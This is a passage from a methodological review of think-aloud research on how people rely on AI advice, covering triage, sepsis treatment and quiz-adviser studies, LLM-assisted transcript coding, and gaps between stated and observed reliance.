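Chen and one co-author coded four participants' sessions together to develop the codes, then divided up the other 22. They wrote one spreadsheet row per decision, without knowing whether the decision was correct, and only afterwards filled in columns for the first answer, the final answer and the AI's prediction. Only one person coded most of the rows, so those codes can't be compared with a second coder's.

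From the speech, the researchers identified three routes by which people came to override the AI.

1. They had a strong view of the answer. One participant knew something about truck drivers' pay and said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction."
2. They knew something about the features that discredited the AI's reasoning. One correctly rejected "teacher" because the biography, like those of two professors shown as examples, mentioned sophisticated art venues.
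3. They saw a sign that the AI was unreliable on this case, most often because it had been wrong about both similar examples.

On their own, people answered correctly about 60 percent of the time in both tasks. With feature-based explanations, they scored 61 percent on incomes and 64 percent on biographies, close to the 62.5 percent they would have scored by always following the AI. With example-based explanations, they scored 71 percent on both, better than people or the AI alone.

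Chen and colleagues also sorted the decisions by whether the person's first answer and the AI's advice were right. Their counts show how often people kept a right answer when the AI gave wrong advice, and how often they took right advice after first answering wrong.

| Task | Kept a right answer: feature-based | Kept a right answer: example-based | Took right advice: feature-based | Took right advice: example-based |
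|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 of 14 (43%) | 9 of 18 (50%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Biography | 7 of 17 (41%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 13 of 18 (72%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |

People followed the AI somewhat more when they saw feature-based explanations, whether it was right or wrong. When they saw examples, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its good advice.

The log and the speech agree most closely on the third route. When the screen showed that the AI had been wrong about both examples, people kept their right answer in 13 of 15 decisions. When it had been right about at least one, they did so in 11 of 23. In almost all of the cases where the AI had been wrong about both, people also commented on those failures and said they felt surer of their own view. None of these facts would be convincing alone, and even together they don't prove that seeing the failures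 led people to keep their answers. Chen and colleagues didn't randomly assign which cases showed two failures, so those cases may have differed in other ways.

### Small numbers

These counts are small. Keeping 7 of 17 right biography answers with feature-based explanations is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 22 to 64 percent. Across both tasks, people kept 13 of 31 right answers with feature-based explanations and 24 of 38 with example-based ones. A gap that large would arise by chance about 8 times in 100 even if the decisions were independent, which they weren't, because each person made several. Most of the gap comes from the biographies. Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory and ask readers to focus on the trends.

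The problem gets worse as the coding gets finer. A study that begins with 416 spoken decisions, as this one did, can have only 17 left once the researcher limits the analysis to one task, one kind of explanation, and cases where the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. If the researcher then divides those 17 by outcome and by what people said, some groups will have three or four decisions, perhaps all from the same person. Those decisions are useful as examples of what can happen, but percentages calculated from them are nearly meaningless.

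### Ten abandoned answers

In 10 of those 17 biography decisions, the person switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In three of the ten, people said they had only a weak sense of what the answer should be. In three more, they agreed with the AI's explanation. In the remaining four, they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but went with the AI's prediction anyway.

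Those four decisions are the most interesting in the study because they go against a common account of overreliance, that a plausible explanation persuades people. The transcripts are good evidence that this didn't happen in these four cases. A log couldn't have provided that evidence, since all ten decisions look the same in a log.

The code "disagrees with the explanation, follows the AI" describes what these people did, but it doesn't explain what changed their minds. They may have thought the AI had picked up on something the highlights failed to show. They may also have reread the biography, decided for themselves that it sounded like a different profession, and only then looked at the highlights. Or they may have had no strong view left after trying to make sense of the coloured words, and accepted the AI's answer. Chen and colleagues favour something like this last account. They argue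 that feature-based explanations disrupt people's intuition, particularly when people agree with the explanation or can't reason about it. But a person who thinks a highlighted word is meaningless has reasoned about it and rejected it, so the four cases don't fit that account especially well.

The silent first round makes this harder to resolve. Each of these people initially had a reason, or at least a hunch, for the right answer, but nobody recorded it. If a participant had first said "adjunct, so professor", the researchers could have checked whether she noticed the word "adjunct" the second time. Chen and colleagues reasonably kept the first round silent to save time and avoid tiring people. A later study could ask half the participants to think aloud in the first round, or it could replay such decisions to participants straight afterwards.

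Some people might also have changed their answers without any AI. The study can't show how many, because every case was shown the second time with a prediction. In the same condition, when the AI agreed with a right first answer, people abandoned it in only 2 of 47 decisions. This suggests that the AI caused most of the 10 changes in 17 decisions when it was wrong. But seeing the AI agree would discourage people from changing their answers, and the cases the AI got wrong were probably harder for people too.

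The other six decisions are less clear than their codes make them look, because the AI's answer was already on the screen when people spoke. That answer may have caused the doubts they voiced, or made the explanation look reasonable.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that think-aloud data can't isolate the effect of one kind of intuition or show precisely why someone made a decision, and that their three routes may overlap. They also warn that speaking may have made people more engaged than usual, and that judging each case on their own first may have strengthened people's own views. The tasks had low stakes, and the participants were highly educated, with 73 percent holding graduate degrees and 42 percent calling themselves experts in machine learning or AI tools. The interviews also give reason to be cautious about preferences, since 7 of the 11 people who preferred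 feature-based explanations had done better with examples.

*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) tests whether transcripts contain information that decisions don't. In the study, 72 people thought aloud before choosing between gambles. A language model then proposed mathematical models of how each person chose, using either the choices alone or the choices and the speech. The researchers tested these models on ten further choices by the same person. Models that drew on speech fitted those choices better for 43 of the 72 people (59.7 percent), so the speech did carry extra information, though it didn't help for the other 29. A reliance researcher could similarly check whether the codes from a nurse's first twenty letters improve predictions of when she will switch during the last ten.

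### Silent decisions

Some rows will have no speech in them, and in some studies it's reasonable to delete them. Wurgaft and colleagues wanted to map the steps people took in an arithmetic game, and a silent trial has no steps to map. They dropped trials that lacked relevant speech and removed everyone who had lost at least half their trials this way. They ended up with usable speech from 541 of the 640 people who were supposed to think aloud.

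Deleting rows with no speech is much riskier in a reliance study, because people may be quietest when they accept advice at a glance. Suppose nurses face wrong advice 100 times and say nothing in 40 of those cases. They follow the advice in 28 of the 40 silent cases and 24 of the 60 where they speak. Their true rate of overreliance is 52 percent, but a researcher who deletes the silent rows will report 40 percent. Researchers should therefore keep all the rows in any calculation from the log, and report separately how often people followed the advice when they spoke and when they were silent.

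Coding can also wrongly treat silence as a "no". Zhang and colleagues recorded whether students voiced any planning in each clip, and found it in 27 percent of ordinary clips and 21 percent of those with gaming. A student who planned silently counts as not having planned, and the researchers acknowledge that people choose what to say. Coding each clip as "said it", "spoke but didn't say it" or "silent" would at least separate the last two cases.

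Transcription software can hide silences too. Whisper, which both teams used, sometimes outputs a stock phrase such as "Thank you" for a silent recording, and Wurgaft and colleagues had to filter these phrases out. In a triage study, a coder could mistake a "Thank you" just after the advice appears for the nurse's own words. Researchers should also listen to a few recordings to check whether the software has kept sounds like "hm", which may be the only sign that the nurse hesitated.

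### Why counting remarks doesn't measure influence

Researchers who count codes can easily assume that people mention most often what influences them most. Backlund and colleagues openly used counts this way. They counted how often doctors spoke of each fact as a reason for or against the drug, excluding near-repetitions, and used the total as an index of the fact's importance. Cholesterol had the highest total.

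Cholesterol may well have been the most important fact, but the number of mentions can't establish that. The decision was about a cholesterol drug, so the doctors had good reason to talk about cholesterol. A nurse might spend five sentences sorting out a confusing list of medicines that makes no difference to her answer, then change her answer because the patient smokes, which she mentions only once.

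A long passage doesn't show that someone thought carefully, either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, students averaged 105 words per clip when gaming the program and 74 otherwise. This may be partly because they read the program's hints and feedback aloud more often while gaming it. Similarly, a nurse who reads the AI's explanation aloud will look talkative and engaged even if she accepts it without thinking.

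Backlund and colleagues learned more from the direction of the doctors' remarks than from their number. Some doctors treated a patient's smoking as a reason to prescribe, and others as a reason not to. The researchers had expected this kind of split, because one doctor may see smoking as an added risk and another may think the patient should try quitting first.

To measure influence, researchers have to vary the facts and model how the decisions change, as Morris and colleagues did with homes and films. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, the plan for a study of doctors' treatment decisions, takes this approach with invented patients. According to the plan, such a model may not describe what the doctor was thinking. A single model fitted to all the doctors could also miss the split over smoking, because the two opposite effects would partly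 cancel out. Researchers can therefore use transcripts to discover that a fact matters in two ways, then vary that fact in an experiment to measure how much it matters.

### Coding with language models

Wurgaft and colleagues' two human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 trials by hand. At that pace, the full set of 4,947 would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, coded them all in under two hours for $74. The researchers tested seven models, and each agreed with the human coders significantly less than the humans agreed with each other. They judged the lower agreement worth accepting because the dataset was too large to code by hand.

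How well a model codes transcripts depends heavily on its instructions. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score teachers' interviews on four mathematical themes. With their first draft of the instructions, kappa was between 0.36 and 0.43. After they clarified the definitions and examples, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.61. It was highest when the model also reasoned in steps and coded each interview ten times, with the most frequent code used as the final one. Even then, the model got all four themes right in fewer than half of the interviews.

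Tang and colleagues accepted their instructions only after the model scored above 0.61 on five interviews. With the same basic instructions, the model scored 0.49 on 60 new interviews. A researcher who refines a prompt until it does well on a few transcripts and then reports that score will probably overstate the model's accuracy.

Other results are better. *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) reports kappas above 0.6 on three themes in 204 passages of transcribed speech, after the researchers tuned the prompts and settings. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), six language models applied a codebook to 198 conversations that the author had not used to write it, and agreed with the author's labels at 0.84 to 0.91. When the same models used rules that the author wrote before developing the codebook, agreement was only 0.68 to 0.81.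 The conversations were written, though, which makes them easier to follow than the muttered fragments of someone thinking aloud.

The closest test on think-aloud speech used a more recent model. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol timestamped transcripts and the players' moves, and asked it to find when each player first understood each rule of a game. They reviewed 100 of its codes and found 97 correct. They also had it classify the purpose of players' actions. All 30 of the classifications they checked were correct, though with so few checks the true error rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. They recorded whether each code was based on something the player said or on what the player did next. A reliance study should do the same, because if the model codes a nurse as trusting the advice on the grounds that she switched to it, the researcher can't use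 that code to explain why she switched.

Checking a model's label is also a different task from coding the passage afresh. A researcher who sees the label first may accept a doubtful one for the same reasons as a nurse who sees "urgent" before reading the letter. In *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026), GPT-5 coded students' conversations with AI, and a human coder then inspected and corrected every label. This check was thorough, but it would be more convincing if someone had also coded a sample without seeing the model's labels.

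Even moderate error rates can badly distort a comparison. Suppose nurses go back to the letter 60 percent of the time with one display and 40 percent with another. If a model codes 75 percent of passages correctly, whether or not the nurse went back, the coded rates will be 55 and 45 percent, which is half the real difference. If the model makes more mistakes with one display than the other, perhaps because nurses use different words, the coding can also show a difference that doesn't exist.

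In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often coding text with language models leads to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 text-coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses. Codes from the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, more often by missing a real effect than by showing a false one. A researcher could also produce a statistically significant result for 94 percent of the hypotheses where there was no effect, by choosing among models and prompt wordings. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes, but researchers can still keep rewording a prompt until they get the result they want. They should therefore settle on the model and the prompt before they look at how the codes relate to reliance.

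Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels with no machine coding kept false positives to around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers mixed human and machine labels without a statistical correction. An analysis with so few labels will miss many real effects, but a think-aloud study often needs only a few hundred labels. At Wurgaft and colleagues' pace, one person would need about 124 hours to code all 750 of the nurses' passages. If the nurse and the AI disagree on eight of every thirty letters, the 200 passages about those letters matter most and would take about 33 hours. Two people could code all of these, and a model could code the rest.

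### From transcripts to silent logs

Think-aloud sessions can also help researchers interpret logs that have no speech. Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, studied 36 graduate students who used an AI assistant for data analysis homework. To interpret the students' clicks and prompts, the researchers reviewed five logs alongside screen recordings and five more alongside think-aloud recordings. They then wrote a codebook of ways to use AI, such as asking it to suggest a plan, explain an error or criticise a result. Coding one log by hand took over two hours, even with a video, so they had Claude Sonnet 4 apply the codebook to 7,315 logged events from 28 students.

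One of the researchers checked 10 percent of the labels and found 75 percent of those correct. Accuracy was higher for whether a step had succeeded (81 percent) than for how the student had used AI (71 percent), probably because success is easier to see in a log than intention.

A hospital could do the same with triage. Ten nurses might think aloud to help researchers learn what a long pause or a scroll back to the letter usually means, and a model could then code thousands of ordinary shifts. But this assumes that a scroll means the same thing when nobody is listening. People who agree to think aloud may also be unusual. The students in Ma and colleagues' study volunteered to do so in return for bonus credit. Before coding any silent shifts, the researchers could test the model on a few think-aloud sessions that they hadn't used for the codebook, having it code them from the logs alone and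 comparing its codes with what the nurses said.

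## Testing what transcripts suggest: the sepsis treatment studies

US researchers ran two think-aloud studies and used the transcripts to find patterns in how clinicians respond to AI advice about sepsis. They then looked for those patterns in a larger group who weren't thinking aloud, in a randomised experiment they published in October 2026.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that narrow blood vessels), or both. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, so they may later give diuretics to remove it. Experts often disagree about what a particular patient needs. A doctor treating sepsis can take half of the AI's advice, or take it two hours later, whereas the triage nurse can only accept or reject the label "urgent".

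### Four ways of using advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) had 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from real hospital records. For each patient, the clinician chose whether to increase, decrease or maintain fluids and vasopressors. They had no AI help with the first patient. With the second, they saw a written recommendation from the AI, and with the third, they also saw a chart of the measurements that had most affected how the AI classified the patient. With the fourth, a different chart ranked five possible treatments and showed how often past clinicians had chosen each. Every clinician saw the displays in this order, though the order of the patients varied.

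Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the chart of measurements than when they saw only the recommendation. Neither chart made clinicians agree with the AI more often. Their choices matched its recommendation exactly about 42 percent of the time with every display, compared with 33 percent for the patient they treated without advice.

Clinicians may have rated the AI higher with the chart of measurements because they were getting used to the AI, since the chart always came after the recommendation alone. But another team, which tested a similar AI system without asking doctors to think aloud, also found that explanations made little difference to decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe doses.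 Their fluid doses differed from those chosen without advice by an average of 90 millilitres per hour when they saw the AI's suggestion, and by 85 when they also saw an explanation. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely.

The rise from 33 to 42 percent in the think-aloud study is weak evidence that the AI changed anything. It compares 24 decisions made without advice with 72 made with it, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 30. For two of the four patients, the AI recommended what most attending (senior) physicians had chosen without it. About 24 of the roughly 30 decisions that fully matched the AI's advice also matched the physicians' usual choice, so many might have been the same without the AI.

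Two of the researchers coded transcripts of 12.6 hours of sessions and sorted the clinicians into four groups, based on the three decisions each clinician had made with AI.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What the transcripts showed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | No sign that the AI affected any decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted parts of the advice and rejected, adjusted or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | They either followed the advice completely or decided for themselves |
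| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of the advice every time |

Negotiation was the most common pattern, which the researchers had not expected. One clinician decided to follow a recommendation to start vasopressors, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and added some. Another didn't object to the recommended vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids didn't work. The log would record this as a rejection of the vasopressor, although the clinician had only postponed it.

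The paper is less clear about how often this happened. According to its text, the negotiators agreed with the advice on either fluids or vasopressors, but not both, in 14 of their 36 decisions. In a summary chart, the number who accepted one but not the other is nine. The paper doesn't explain the difference, some of which may come from clinicians who agreed with part of the advice without being swayed by it.

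### Did seven clinicians ignore the AI?

The "ignore" label is based entirely on what the seven clinicians said. In 3 of their 21 decisions with AI, they knew its advice was there but never mentioned it, and their silence doesn't show whether they had read it.

In the other 18 decisions, participants mentioned the advice. Some criticised it, some found it reassuring and others became less sure of their own plan. One said it made them think more about vasopressors, when normally "I would've just given the fluid bolus and not thought about it." This person considered the advice before keeping to their own plan, which is different from not reading it.

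Even the claim that the AI left their decisions unchanged is hard to check. Nobody recorded what the clinicians would have done for the same patient before they saw the advice. Their only decision without AI was about a different patient and always came first. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians prescribed doses before and after seeing an AI's suggestion, and changed them in 105 of 228 trials (46 percent). Some might have changed their minds without the AI, and a changed dose isn't always closer to the AI's. But counting changed doses doesn't depend on anyone mentioning the AI.

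Eye tracking could show whether the silent clinicians looked at the advice, but not whether it affected them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 physicians in a simulated intensive care room. They found no strong link between how much physicians looked at the AI's screen and how far they moved their doses towards its advice. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a weak link.

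The groups may not be lasting types of clinician either. By the researchers' count, the AI influenced 27 of the 72 decisions made with it, or 37.5 percent. If every clinician had that same chance of being influenced each time, about six of the 24 would show no influence in all three of their decisions, and about one would show influence in all three. In the study, seven showed no influence and two showed influence every time. Someone who ignored the AI three times might well have negotiated with it over a fourth patient. The transcripts are good evidence that clinicians sometimes accept part of a recommendation, but they do little to show that "ignorers" and "negotiators" are distinct groups.

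### Explaining decisions to a trainee

In their next study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) coded individual thoughts instead of sorting people into groups. They recorded 25 physicians in specialist training as they treated four patients, three with AI and one without. The researchers tested seven AI displays, and each physician saw three. Some displays recommended a treatment, while others predicted the patient's risk, pointed out unusual features of the case or showed what past clinicians had done.

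The researchers asked the physicians to talk to them as they would to a trainee shadowing them. Doctors in teaching hospitals are used to doing this, so it probably felt more natural than speaking to nobody. But this instruction calls for explanations, which go beyond Ericsson and Simon's first two levels of verbalization and may have changed how the physicians decided.

One patient, whom the researchers called Richard, had received a lot of fluid and was having more trouble breathing. All the AI displays for him mentioned diuretics. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of those 12 prescribed them. Of the six who treated him without AI, only one considered diuretics.

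All 25 physicians had the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain the difference, but they could have exaggerated it. A physician who sees "diuretics" on the screen is likely to discuss them with a trainee, while one who doesn't may think of them and silently dismiss them. The prescriptions are less open to this problem, and they differed in the same direction. Nine of the 19 physicians who saw a display prescribed diuretics, compared with at most one of the six who didn't. But the groups are small, and even the larger gap, in how many physicians considered diuretics, would arise by chance about 7 times in 100.

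The case of another patient, Deborah, shows how an AI can influence a decision without recommending anything. One display highlighted her history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids, but her notes also recorded a recent scan that had found no current valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw this display looked for other signs to resolve the contradiction and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six who treated her without AI gave more than a litre. The warning seems to have made physicians more willing to give fluid, because they responded to it by checking evidence that eased their concern.

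### Agreement without admitted influence

Many physicians agreed with the AI after making up their minds, but said that it hadn't influenced them. The researchers excluded these physicians from "confirmation", their code for cases where the AI supported a plan that a physician already had. This kept them from treating every match as influence, but it also meant accepting physicians' accounts of what had caused their decisions, which people are especially poor at judging.

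In Richard's case, physicians gave differing accounts of whether the AI had influenced them. The researchers didn't rely on these accounts, because they also saw a link between seeing diuretics mentioned and prescribing them. They took this link as a sign of influence that some physicians may not have noticed.

That link deserves more weight than the denials, though it can't show which physicians the AI influenced. A physician who says "I'd have given diuretics anyway" may be right, since one physician considered them without prompting. It would be safer to give such cases their own code, "agrees, denies influence", and report how many there were. The "confirmation" code leaves out influence that physicians denied or didn't notice.

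Other codes could overstate the AI's influence. All six physicians who saw a direct recommendation for Richard accepted its advice to withdraw one of his two vasopressors. The researchers coded this as "acceptance", meaning that a physician without a plan adopts the AI's. But most of the physicians who saw other displays, or none, also favoured withdrawing the drug, so some or all of the six may have made the same decision without the AI.

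### From transcripts to an experiment

For the experiment in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) recruited 228 critical care physicians, who worked online without thinking aloud. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their plan before collecting data. Each physician treated four to six patients from a set of six that included Richard, Deborah and the other two from the previous study. The AI gave no advice on one randomly chosen patient, so decisions without AI no longer always came first.

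The researchers drew on the think-aloud studies when choosing what to measure. From the February study, they took eight kinds of influence, such as second-guessing a plan, that physicians could select from after each patient. The treatment options also included conditional plans, such as giving some fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the fluid didn't help. The clinician in 2023 had described this compromise, but the earlier log had no way to record it.

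Five sepsis experts scored every possible treatment from 1 to 7 without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers called a choice optimal if it had the highest score for that patient. Some physicians received a single recommendation, others two or three options to consider, and the rest up to three options to avoid.

| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
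|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The advice was often poor because the researchers had chosen complicated patients, for whom their AI performed worse than usual. Physicians given a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. They also did significantly better than those shown options to avoid, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049) in the preregistered analysis, which used the full scores instead of the share of optimal choices. No kind of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than having no AI.

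These results cast doubt on a suggestion that Sivaraman and colleagues drew from the 2023 transcripts, that showing clinicians several treatments might help them negotiate with the AI. In the experiment, physicians shown several options chose optimal treatments less often than those shown one recommendation, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). When the suggestions were poor, physicians shown several options chose one of them 17.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent for physicians without AI.

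### One step away from the advice

To look for negotiation in the log, the researchers arranged the treatments in a grid, with fluids and diuretics on one axis and vasopressors on the other. A plan was "adjacent" to the AI's if it matched on one axis and was one step away on the other. In this simplified grid, which leaves out the conditional plans, the AI has recommended up to a litre of fluid and one vasopressor.

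| | Diuretics | No fluid | Up to 1 litre | More than 1 litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No vasopressor** | Other | Other | Adjacent | Other |
| **One vasopressor** | Other | Adjacent | AI's plan | Adjacent |
| **Several vasopressors** | Other | Other | Adjacent | Other |

A physician who accepts the recommended vasopressor but gives no fluid ends up with a plan adjacent to the AI's. A physician who ignores the AI may choose the same treatment by coincidence. The researchers therefore compared physicians who saw the advice with physicians who treated the same patients without it. These are the figures for a single recommendation.

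| Physicians' choice | Without AI | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's plan | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| An adjacent plan | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| Any other plan | 58.7% | 40.0% |

Physicians were more than three times as likely to choose the AI's plan if they had seen it. Poor advice shifted their choices about as much as good advice did, so part of the shift was probably overreliance. The share of adjacent plans fell from 48.7 to 21.3 percent when the advice was good, probably because many physicians took the AI's plan instead, and rose from 25.5 to 38.8 percent when it was poor. These changes cancelled out, so the unchanged overall share is not good evidence against negotiation.

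The researchers call this rise *advice adaptation*, meaning that physicians moved towards a weak recommendation and improved on it. They also found that when the advice was poor, plans next to the AI's on the grid were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. That could be because the best treatment for those patients happened to be next to the AI's plan, in which case a physician who worked it out alone would choose it too.

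The better evidence for adaptation is therefore the rise from 25.5 to 38.8 percent, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The change in adjacent plans differed significantly between good and poor advice, but most of that difference comes from the fall when the advice was good. The percentages also imply that the recommendation was good for only two of the six patients, so anything unusual about those two could affect the comparison. The researchers also added this analysis after they collected the data. The experiment is some evidence that physicians adapt advice, as the transcripts suggested, but a new experiment would have to test this as its main question.

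### What physicians reported and what they chose

Physicians who were shown a single recommendation were significantly more likely than the other two groups to report that the AI had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. This fits the log, where they moved towards the AI's plan and made the best decisions of the three groups.

Physicians' reports match their choices less well in the group that saw several options. These physicians reported the two influences less often, but the rate at which they chose a plan the AI had mentioned rose from 15.6 to 38.5 percent, a slightly bigger increase than in the group with one recommendation. Matching one of three plans is easier than matching a single one, so the increases aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone relying on the reports alone would probably underestimate how much the options influenced physicians.

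These comparisons are between groups, so they can't show whether the physicians who reported second-guessing were the ones who changed their plans. The published summary of the reports gives the number of physicians who selected each influence at least once, while the choices are counted per decision. Even matching each report to its decision wouldn't show who changed their plans, because physicians didn't record a first answer before seeing the advice.

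Sivaraman and colleagues think the single recommendation probably helped because it made physicians reconsider the patient. Apart from the questionnaire, their main evidence is that seven of the 158 physicians who left comments said the AI had made them think harder or re-evaluate the case. Five of the seven had received a single recommendation. One said it felt like "someone else was watching over me judging my decision." If the recommendation helped by creating that feeling, a message saying "please check this case again" might have worked just as well. No group received such a message, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a second look.

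Physicians' opinions of the system did not show how well they used it. Decision quality differed between the three kinds of advice, but usability ratings did not differ significantly. In 2023, by contrast, an explanation had raised the ratings without changing agreement.

### What a simpler log would have missed

Physicians followed the single recommendation in 27 percent of decisions. A reader who had only a log of whether they followed it might conclude that they ignored it in the other 73 percent and decided as they would have without AI.

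If so, the physicians should have made worse decisions than they did. Suppose they followed the AI equally often whether it was right or wrong. The roughly 27 percent of decisions in which they followed it would have been optimal 31.8 percent of the time, the AI's own rate, and the rest would have been optimal at roughly the unaided rate of 47.1 percent. Overall, about 43 percent would have been optimal, but 56.3 percent were. Some of the gap may be chance. Any remaining gap means that physicians followed the AI more often when it was right, or that its advice improved decisions in which they didn't follow it. Researchers could detect the first with a log of whether physicians followed the AI in each case, combined with the right answers. To detect the second, they would also need to know which treatment each physician chose instead.

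Margaret, one of the two new patients, is the clearest example. Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation for her were 24 percentage points more likely than those without AI to choose a conditional plan, which was to start a vasopressor only if fluids failed. The AI could not have recommended this, because its model didn't include conditional plans. Each of those choices would count as a rejection of the AI's advice in a log that recorded only whether physicians followed it.

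## When stated and logged reliance disagree

In the sepsis experiment, physicians' reports of the AI's influence fitted their choices in one group and seemed to understate that influence in another. There is a similar problem with the nurse's interview, in which she said she mostly went by her own reading. Suppose the AI disagreed with her on 8 of the 30 letters and she switched to its answer on 5. Her statement would be true, because she kept her first answer on 25 letters. But a researcher could use the same log to contradict her, because she sided with the AI in most of their disagreements.

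Several recent studies compare what people say about relying on AI with records of what they did. Some collected both from the same people, but others took the statements from one group and the records from another, so they can't show which individuals were wrong about their own reliance.

### Low ratings for an adviser people followed

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students answer 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser, the language model GPT-4.5, and answered them again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students learned the right answer after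 each conversation. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the student's first answer and was right about half the time.

Afterwards, the same students rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation and how often it had been wrong.

| Adviser's record | Would follow it in a real situation | How often it was wrong | Followed it on the last question |
|---|---|---|---|
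| Always right | 4.1 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 4.6 | 80% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 5.6 | 61% |

The bottom row looks like a contradiction. It is especially odd because there were only two options, so if the adviser was always wrong, the option it didn't recommend was always right. Students who had noticed the pattern had good reason to keep their own answers when it disagreed with them.

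But the students had been unusually unsure of their answers to the last question, with an average confidence of 21 percent. Jones and colleagues estimate from the students' confidence that about 40 percent would have switched by chance. They had to estimate this because nobody reconsidered a question without advice. If they are right, the discredited adviser accounts for only about 21 of the 61 percentage points, which is still a real effect.

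Students also gave the rating after learning the answer to the last question, so those whom the adviser had just misled now knew it had been wrong. They were rating a "real situation", where they might be more careful than in a quiz. And 2.5 on a seven-point scale can't be converted into a percentage of decisions to compare with 61 percent. The groups came out in the same order on both measures. A different order would have been a clear conflict between the rating and the behaviour.

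In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues ended with a question that each student had already answered correctly and with high confidence. Of the students who had received feedback and talked to an adviser that was always wrong, 21 percent followed its advice. The researchers expected about 3 percent by chance, and the difference wasn't quite significant. So people can mostly resist an adviser with a terrible record if they have a good answer of their own, but they may follow it when they have nothing better to go on.

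### When ratings do better than behaviour

Ratings can also reflect the quality of advice more closely than decisions do. Jones and colleagues repeated their first experiment with 128 students who never learned the right answers. On the last question, these students followed the adviser about equally often whether it had been right always (90 percent), half the time (88 percent) or never (89 percent). Yet when they rated how often the adviser was wrong, they gave the one that was always right a lower score (3.0) than the other two (4.0 each).

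Their earlier decisions followed a different pattern. In the first four conversations, when the adviser disagreed with them, students followed the always-right adviser 83 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 53 percent of the time. They seem to have found the always-wrong adviser's false claims less convincing on questions they knew something about. Their ratings may have drawn on all five conversations, while the headline measure of behaviour came from one. Jones and colleagues also suggest that students may have inferred their ratings from how often they had disagreed with the adviser. In that case the ratings would match the behaviour because they were based on it, and would be weak evidence of what the students had thought at the time.

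In another of their experiments, ratings and behaviour agreed well. Some people talked to an AI adviser and others to a human participant playing the same part, and all received feedback. On the last question, 90 percent followed an AI adviser with a perfect record, compared with 55 percent for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the shares barely differed, at 51 and 45 percent. A perfect record also raised ratings of reliability for AI advisers but not for human ones.

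### Predicting one's own use of AI

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed people simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist, and asked whether they would prefer to do each one alone or with AI. People chose AI for 33 percent of tasks. Other people, who did the tasks with a chatbot available, used it for 47 percent. The gap was wider for the easier versions of the tasks (20 percent stated, 38 percent used) than for the harder ones (46 percent stated, 57 percent used).

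Yu and colleagues asked one group whether they would use AI and observed whether a different group did, because they worried that anyone who had just said "I'd do this myself" would then feel bound to. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the study can show only that one group used AI more than a similar group said it would.

The question was also about preference, and people don't always do what they prefer. Someone might prefer to do sums in her head but use the chatbot because it is there and the study is dull. Using AI may also make people more likely to keep using it, which they are unlikely to allow for when they consider each task in the abstract. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without AI, then let them choose whether to use it. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5 percent of the later tasks, and the others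 for 27.7 percent.

People also expected AI to save them 56 seconds per task, but it saved about 8. They judged quite accurately how long they would take alone, but they thought tasks with AI would take half as long as they actually took. Given the savings they expected, it is surprising that they predicted too little AI use.

### Remembering what one asked

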